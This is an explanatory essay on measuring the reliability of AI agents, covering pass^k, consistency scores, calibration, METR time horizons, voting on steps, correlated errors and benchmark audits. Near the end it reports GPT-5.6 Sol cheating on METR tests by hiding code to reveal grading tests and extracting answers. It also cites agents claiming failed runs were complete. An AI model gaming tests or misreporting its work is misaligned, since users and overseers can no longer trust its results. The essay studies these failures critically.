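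Deeper integration could still be useful. A model that planned with explicit rules might waste fewer attempts on invalid plans, and classical planners still need far less compute. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners also have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. These are reasons to expect a hybrid to give better answers or use less compute, but they don't show that a guarantee requires one.

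Failure-free testing can support a modest guarantee for a purely neural model without a proof. If nobody can formally define the correct answer, a company that needs certainty will not get it from a hybrid model either.

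## Experiments that repeat a task and change its conditions

Most of the work people want to give AI agents has no formal specification, so developers cannot prove that an agent will do it correctly and must test it on sample tasks. Testers usually run the agent once on each task and report the share it completes. One run per task cannot distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that has an even chance on every task. If the testers ran every task again, the first agent would repeat all its results, while about half of the second agent's results would change.

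### Succeeding every time

The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it along with a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds only if it leaves the company's database in the right state. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits code, because a programmer can run tests on several versions and keep one that works, but an agent that handles a refund usually gets only one attempt.

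To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 60%, while its pass^5 is zero because one run failed.

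The best-known figures are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) recounts that the model succeeded on 61% of the shop's tasks in a single attempt, but that its pass^8 was only 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it had always solved the same 61% of tasks, and about 2% (0.61⁸) if it had had an independent 61% chance on every attempt at every task. The actual figure suggests that it solved some tasks nearly every time and others only sometimes.

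A buyer therefore can't calculate pass^k from a single-run score. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks and also found that the assumption behind the 2% figure systematically fails.

Even repeated runs prove little about an agent's reliability on any one task if there are only a few of them. Five successes in five runs show with 95% confidence only that the agent's chance of success on that task is above 55%, by the same calculation used for failure-free testing.

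### Four parts of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues reviewed safety practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and railways, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve measures for AI agents.

| Concern | Question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Variation in outcomes, actions and cost |
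| Robustness | Does it still work when wording, data formats or tools change? | Accuracy after the change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how much harm could result? | Share of tasks without a violation, average severity of violations |

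The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The other 24 airline tasks had errors in the answer key. Where possible, the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers, but results still varied, partly because rounding errors depend on how many requests a server is handling at once.

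The researchers then gave the agents five rewordings of each task, changed the format of data and tools, and injected faults into 20% of the agents' calls to outside software. They also asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded.

### Scoring four successes out of five

The outcome-consistency score for a task is:

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. For four successes in five runs, p̂ is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36.

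Under the formula in an earlier preprint, this agent would have scored zero. The researchers divided the variance of the five results by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the ratio from 1. They calculated the variance with a standard correction for small samples, which divides by four instead of five. The corrected variance is 0.20 and the ratio is 0.20/0.16, or 1.25, so the result is −0.25, which their program raised to zero. Every task with mixed results scored zero for the same reason.

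The researchers have since dropped the correction, according to their results page, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The new formula also implies a different divisor. Without the correction, the variance is exactly p̂(1 − p̂), so the old ratio would always be 1 and every mixed task would still score zero. Dividing instead by 0.25, the largest possible variance for a set of passes and failures, gives a score of 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 0.36.

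The new score somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success should score zero, but over five runs it will score 0.20 on average, because some sets of five come out 4–1 or 5–0 by luck. An agent that fails consistently also scores as high as one that succeeds consistently. On the tracker, which combines the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent completes 17% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate completes 80% and scores 0.85.

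Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, and Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in newer models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different sequence. Suppose an agent finds a customer's order, checks the stock, charges the card and ships the goods. On the next run, it charges the card before it checks the stock. The mix of actions is identical, so the score for mix is 1, but two of the four positions have changed, so the score for sequence is 0.5. Across the agents, scores for mix ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 and scores for sequence from 0.58 to 0.78. The sequence matters because an agent interrupted after charging the card but before checking the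 stock could leave a customer paying for goods that are out of stock.

### Rewordings and broken tools

If an agent completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 68% after rewording, its robustness score for wording is 68/80, or 0.85. The researchers cap the score at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better after the change.

On the tracker, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for tool faults, but only two do so for rewordings, where scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm, whereas an agent searching the web may start with a mistake and build on it.

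The fault test may have been milder than the 20% figure suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the test program retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before it returns an error to the agent. All three retries fail for only 10.5% of faults. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, agents saw an error in about 2% of calls, and would have seen none in about 65% of tasks that took 20 calls. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can cope with a tool that stays broken.

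The rewordings were also supposed to keep the meaning exactly, but at least one did not. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one rewording of it asks for the population of Paris, which removes a step. Other rewordings could make a task harder by leaving out a detail, and a lower score would then be due to the missing detail rather than the agent.

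Comparing averages can also hide changes in results on individual tasks. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its accuracy would stay the same and its robustness score would be 1. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of pass^k and uses paired statistical tests to compare repeated runs of each task before and after a change. A firm that has approved an agent for particular tasks needs this kind of comparison whenever the developer updates the model.

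### What an agent's confidence is worth

An agent's stated confidence can match its success rate on average without showing which tasks it failed. Calibration measures whether confidence matches the success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and is calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome.

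Suppose two agents each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks. One gives every task 70% confidence, while the other gives 95% to its successes and 30% to its failures.

| | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform agent | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Selective agent | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The selective agent is worse calibrated but far more useful, because a firm could send every task below 50% confidence to a person and let the agent handle the rest alone. The firm can't use the uniform agent's confidence to decide which tasks to send to a person.

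Recent models are better calibrated. Calibration scores on the tracker range from 0.36 to 0.93 across all 15 models. Discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest value. On GAIA, discrimination has not noticeably improved and is worse in some of the newest models. It has generally improved on τ-bench, but it started low. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside low-confidence tasks raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

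This is a serious obstacle to unsupervised use that relies on abstention. Kotte's best general-purpose score, agreement among ten repeated answers, is harder to use with agents because each repetition might issue another refund. Rabanser and colleagues relied on self-assessment because companies that rent access to the leading models cannot inspect the models' internal workings.

An agent's closing message can be misleading too. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models running in Claude Code, in which three quarters of failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and reports all 60 as complete, along with 30 of its 40 failures. If a firm accepts only the runs reported as complete, the success rate among the runs it accepts rises from 60% to just 67%.

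### Safety scores and rare failures

To measure safety, the researchers had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for broken rules. On τ-bench, the rules prohibited changing bookings without authorisation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks and giving in to customers who pressed for exceptions. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

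This evidence depends on GPT-4o as the judge, which may miss violations and is older than most of the models it judged. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is an imperfect judge and want human checks in future work.

The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of violation rate and average severity, so it can make serious failures look minor. One agent on the tracker broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 out of 1, and still scored 0.97. An agent that caused harm of the highest severity in 3% of tasks, and was otherwise faultless, would get the same score.

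The τ-bench sample is also too small to rule out rare severe violations. If an agent completed all 130 runs (five of each of 26 tasks) without any, its true rate of severe violations could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. If all five runs of a task always turned out the same way, the 130 runs would provide only as much information as 26 independent runs, and the rate could be as high as 11%.

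The researchers used one set-up (the program that runs the model and gives it tools) for each benchmark, and they accept that another set-up could produce a different reliability profile. Their repairs to the GAIA set-up show how much this can matter. In the earlier version, agents failed every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet because a software component was missing. Agents could also find the answer key in an input file or on public websites. An agent that copies the answers looks both accurate and consistent, so the current version stops agents from getting the key in these ways.

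### Whether greater capability is enough

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Part of the gap arises because the overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99, so a third of the score had little room to rise. In the tracker's table, the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, which shows a closer link between accuracy and reliability than the headline suggests.

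That pattern gives some support to the view that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. The possible range of pass^8 shows how close to perfect accuracy a model has to be before separate measures become redundant:

| Success rate in a single run | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2% | 61% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

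For a given accuracy, consistency is lowest when every task is equally uncertain and the runs are independent, and highest when results never vary. Two agents with 90% accuracy could therefore differ widely in consistency, while two with 99% accuracy could differ by at most seven percentage points.

Rabanser and colleagues expect models to stay far from perfect scores because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This argument is less convincing for a particular firm. An airline's rebooking requests do not become harder when benchmarks do, so an agent could reach 99% on those requests while scoring poorly on the latest benchmark.

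### Repeated runs with newer models

Later models still give different results on the same task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. Experienced engineers wrote the tasks, and the researchers selected ones that were hard for current models.

| Model | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
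|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (99 tasks) | 9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 4 | 0 |

Astra got full marks every time on 42% of the tasks it had solved at least once, compared with 19% for Opus. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus suits a user who can check several attempts and keep the best, and Astra one who needs a single attempt to be right. But even Astra solved only 15 of the 100 tasks every time.

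A stable average can conceal this variation. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, but the ups and downs cancelled out across the 100 tasks, so its average score, which includes partial credit, had the smallest margin of error from rerunning the tasks, at ±0.4 points.

The table may also overstate how well some models performed. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran attempts that hit a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus and 55 by Gemini. Someone using the agent unsupervised would probably count those attempts as failures.

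Results also vary between attempts on tasks other than programming. *E-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can make exact changes in software products, with no partial credit. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of tasks and all three times on 58.8%, so it had both successes and failures on 28.8% of tasks. For GPT-5.5, the share was 25.4%.

Some agents fail much more predictably. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) counts an attempt at an analytical task as successful only if the agent gets every decision right. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means its three attempts at each task either all succeeded or all failed. GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at every task in a group of 18. An operator who knew this in advance could give those 18 tasks to a person.

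## Long tasks: how errors accumulate and how redundancy corrects them

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 99% of such tasks, it has to get 99.99% of its steps right.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
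| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal, which is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes. A programming agent may introduce a bug, see a test fail and fix the bug. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, the share of its steps that leave a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes recent progress on long tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But an agent can repair only the mistakes that it notices and can still undo. It may not be able to recover a payment to the wrong supplier, for example.

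The arithmetic also overestimates the risk of failure when errors cluster, as when invoice errors are concentrated in a few bad scans. If each misunderstanding spoils ten steps in a row, a 1% average error rate means one misunderstanding per 1,000 steps, so about 90% of 100-step tasks contain none.

### What a time horizon measures

Few real tasks have a known number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

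To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents typically finish several times faster than people.

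A 50% horizon is of little use for judging whether an agent can work unsupervised, because the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. It also doesn't show whether the operator can predict the failures. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

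The horizon is shorter when agents must succeed repeatedly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data that measured the task length at which agents had a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. That length was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, which requires a 50% chance of success in a single run.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one. Measuring that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in their set-up, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%.

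### Predicting more reliable performance

Someone who needs 99% reliability could try to calculate it from the 50% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest way to do this. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, h, is its half-life:

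success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. At a constant failure rate, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore did worse on short tasks than its 50% horizon implies, or better on long ones than its 80% horizon implies.

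Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026 after a new analysis of METR's data. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* fits the data with a curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall, and finds that it falls for every model. This makes the 99% horizon shorter than the half-life model predicts, because more of the failures occur on short tasks. The analysis did not explain the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons. A steeper decline than in other models would have explained it, but Opus 4.5's decline was similar to theirs.

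At high reliability, the estimated horizon depends greatly on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's type of curve, drawn through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about seven seconds. Ord reports that the newer curve can give a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's type, although the two fit the data about equally well. A buyer could not base a guarantee on any of these figures and would have to test the agent on many short tasks of the kind it will do.

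The failure rate measured across many tasks can fall with task length even if agents don't become more reliable as a task goes on. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It completes 58% of two-hour tasks. A single constant rate for all tasks would then predict 34% for four-hour tasks, but the agent completes 45%, because nearly all its successes are on the easier kind.

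Zhao proves that METR's curve alone cannot distinguish these explanations and uses repeated runs to try to separate them. If the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding twice on the one-hour task is easier than succeeding once on the two-hour task. The repeated runs gave no evidence of a falling rate. For five leading models in METR's original data, they suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising rate depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. It disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing.

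These tests assume that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data cannot confirm this, because the two tasks may differ in difficulty as well as length. To test the assumption, researchers would have to run agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

### The latest horizons

Time horizons have grown quickly, but METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR considers any estimate above that length unreliable.

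In Zhao's fits to the newer data, the 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon for nine of ten leading models. A model with that ratio and a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of at most four hours, so it would fail at least one in five four-hour tasks.

How evaluators score cheating can change the estimate even more than the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent program. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such attempts, and METR considers none of the estimates reliable.

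For unsupervised use, a run that cheats should count as a failure, because the user could receive software that passes its automatic tests but doesn't work as intended.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers a wider range of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

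In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's time-horizon trend with OpenAI's data on its own employees' use of agents. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the trend predicted. A time horizon measured on tidy tasks is therefore a poor substitute for measuring an agent on the work it will do.

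### How success falls with duration

A controlled comparison of task lengths needs tasks of different lengths within the same kind of work. Khanal and colleagues wrote 33 tasks for each combination of four durations and three kinds of work: coding, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes and the longest at least two hours. They tested ten models in two set-ups, one of which added a scratchpad for notes.

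| Human time | Average success in a single run |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 51% |
| 2 hours or more | 52% |

These figures average three runs per task without the scratchpad, so they are not pass^3.

Khanal and colleagues report results that give little support to their conclusion that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict. They treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as having four times as many steps as a short one. If errors were independent, a model that completes 93% of short tasks would therefore complete about 75% (0.93⁴) of the longer ones. DeepSeek V3 completed 93% of the short tasks and 85% of the longer ones. Eight of the ten models, including DeepSeek V3, beat the prediction, while GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B fell below it.

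The kind of work mattered more than its duration. With partial credit for incomplete tasks, the average coding score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person was a poor guide to the number of actions an agent needed. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for a coding task of the same length.

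Models that did well on short tasks did not always do well on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 95%, but fell to 67% on the longest, where three other models reached about 80% or more. Giving the agents a scratchpad for notes improved no model's score on tasks of 30 minutes or longer, and lowered the scores of six. Writing and rereading notes took up steps and space that the agents needed for the task.

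Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, arguing that this would bring a model's success rate on long tasks back towards its rate on short ones. But they confuse the success rate of each piece with that of the whole task, which succeeds only if every piece does. A two-hour task contains 24 five-minute pieces. DeepSeek V3 completes 93% of pieces that short, so it would complete all 24 only 17% of the time, compared with the 80% it achieved on the longest tasks without splitting them.

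Splitting a long task into pieces helps when something checks each piece and sends failures back to be redone. With a perfect check and one independent retry, each piece would succeed 99.5% of the time and the whole task 89% of the time.

### Voting on each step

When no perfect check is available, a system can ask several copies of a model for the same step and compare their answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Leading language models attempting the whole puzzle in one go usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but almost never with more.

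The researchers gave each move to several fresh agents, each of which saw only what it needed for that move. The system accepted a proposed move once it was k votes ahead of every other. It also discarded responses that showed signs of trouble, such as excessive length. The system completed all the moves for 20 disks without an error.

The arithmetic is simplest when each step has one right answer and one wrong one. Let p be the probability that a single vote is right, and suppose the votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and reverse every vote. The wrong answer now wins. Because the original sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its reverse. The same ratio applies to every such pair, so:

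chance that the wrong answer wins = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps, so a system making 1,048,575 moves would have about a 34% chance of making them all correctly. Raising k to 4 reduces the rate to about once in 96 million steps and the chance of any error in the whole puzzle to about 1%. This increases the average number of votes per step only from 3.1 to 4.1.

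The system needs many more votes per step when single answers are less reliable. If each answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the system needs a lead of 46 votes to keep the chance of any error at about 1%, which takes an average of 230 votes per step. If that chance is below 50%, voting makes the result worse.

A single run of 1,048,575 independent steps without an error shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system errs on fewer than about 2.9 steps in a million.

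The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide. The current position contains everything an agent needs to know about the past, and a short program can find the best move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the whole puzzle, but they chose it to test execution over many steps. Most office work also requires someone to decide what the steps are.

Isolating each step also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026) studies the same approach on the Towers of Hanoi and on a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. Giving the model only the current position prevents old mistakes from confusing it. But an agent without a record of earlier moves cannot detect that one was wrong, so a mistake that gets past the vote may be permanent. Ordinary agents, by contrast, benefit from repairing earlier mistakes on long tasks.

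### Common-cause failure

Voting corrects errors only if the copies make different ones. Suppose a model is 99% accurate and always gets the same 1% of steps wrong. Every copy gives the same wrong answer on those steps, so the vote is unanimous and the error rate remains 1% however large k is. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail at once.

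Even if the copies share only a small fraction of their errors, those can cause most of the errors that remain after voting. If each copy errs on 1% of steps and one error in 100 is shared by all the copies, voting can remove the other 99 but not that one, so the system will still get one step in 10,000 wrong. Over the million moves of the 20-disk puzzle, that would mean about 100 errors, instead of the 1% chance of a single error in the calculation above.

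Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program showed that separately written programs can share errors too. Students at two American universities wrote the versions, which decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Six versions never failed in the tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

On 1,255 of the million test inputs, at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The teams had worked separately, but they found the same parts of the problem difficult.

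Copies of one language model have even more in common, because they share all their training. In METR's data, repeated runs of the same model on the same task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the results had been independent. Zhao takes this comparison from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. So when an agent fails a task, a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the agent's average success rate suggests.

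Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

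Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent and each picks at random among three wrong options, they will agree on a wrong answer about once in 300 questions. If instead each model is wrong on half the questions the other gets wrong, and their answers match in 60% of those shared errors, they will agree on a wrong answer in 3% of questions, nine times as often. A firm that accepted every answer on which the models agreed would need to measure this rate directly. It can give both models the same labelled cases and count the matching wrong answers, though confirming a very low rate takes as many cases as any other test that must show no failures.

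### Which tasks divide into checkable steps

This method suits a task if someone can write down what each step needs, tell whether two answers are the same, and check an answer before it has an irreversible effect. The best checks rely on different information than the model does, so a single cause is less likely to make both fail.

| Task | Step | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | Read one amount | Compare it with the purchase order |
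| Moving records to a new database | Convert one record | Compare its fields and totals with the original |
| Translating a program | Translate one function | Run the old and new functions on the same inputs |
| Writing a formal proof | Write one step | Run a proof checker |

Three copies of a model may all read a smudged 1 as a 7, but checking the number against the purchase order can reveal the error because the smudge doesn't affect the order. Similarly, running two functions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs is weaker than a proof, but it can catch a mistake that every copy of the model makes.

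Much of the work that divides well is long only because there is a lot of it. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many agents could solve them in parallel. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Hiding that history from each new agent would remove information the agent needs.

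Writing and research are also hard to divide. Two good paragraphs rarely match word for word, so a system cannot choose between them by counting matching answers, and a person may need weeks to find out whether a research direction was good. Agents can still hand over parts of the work for checking, such as the calculations in a report, but these checks do not cover the judgment that connects the parts.

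The division of a task into steps can also be wrong. If a manager tells an invoice system to pay the total before tax when suppliers are owed the total after tax, the agents may all read the specified field correctly and vote unanimously, but every payment will be wrong. Voting on the steps cannot detect this, so someone has to test the finished payments as well.

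## Audits of benchmarks and re-tests in new settings

Testers check finished work against an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. Researchers who audited several widely used benchmarks found that between a sixth and a half of the tasks were faulty. Even a benchmark without errors may be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a new setting, so finding out requires testing the model there.

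### What auditors found

Two groups have audited the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Researchers at Amazon found errors in 24 of them, and Rabanser and colleagues left those 24 out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25. The two lists have 20 tasks in common, so the groups disagreed about nine of the 50.

Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether failed runs should have passed, and the researchers checked each task by hand. In nine tasks, the answer key violated the airline's policy, for example by giving a customer a compensation certificate without first making the change or cancellation that the policy requires. Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had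 faults in the database, tools or grading, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price of a seat but not the cabin.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that they averaged 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The corrected score could still be too high, because the researchers looked for faults among failed runs and would have missed any task whose answer key accepts a wrong action.

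The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real repairs to open-source software, and a program grades solutions with tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI selected the 500 in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review of 138 of the problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

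In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In 26 more, the tests covered work that was not included in the description. One description mentioned a single bug, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and their tests checked all three.

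OpenAI picked problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall error rate would be 16.4%. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would then score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. OpenAI estimates from the two reviews that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

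| Benchmark and reviewers | Tasks reviewed | How the reviewers chose them | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline, Amazon | 50 of 50 | All tasks | 24 |
| τ-bench airline, Kirgis and colleagues | 50 of 50 | All tasks, starting with suspicious failures | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified, engineers | 138 of 500 | o3 did not solve them consistently | 82 |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 |
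| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | The same filter | 249 |

Some faults make a benchmark too easy. The engineers judged that tests which check too little were the main fault in 9.4% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the agents put this at 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about one programmer's audit of the full set, counts only unsolvable tasks, which may be why its figure is lower, at 15% to 24%.

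### Why a 5% error rate rules out a 99% claim

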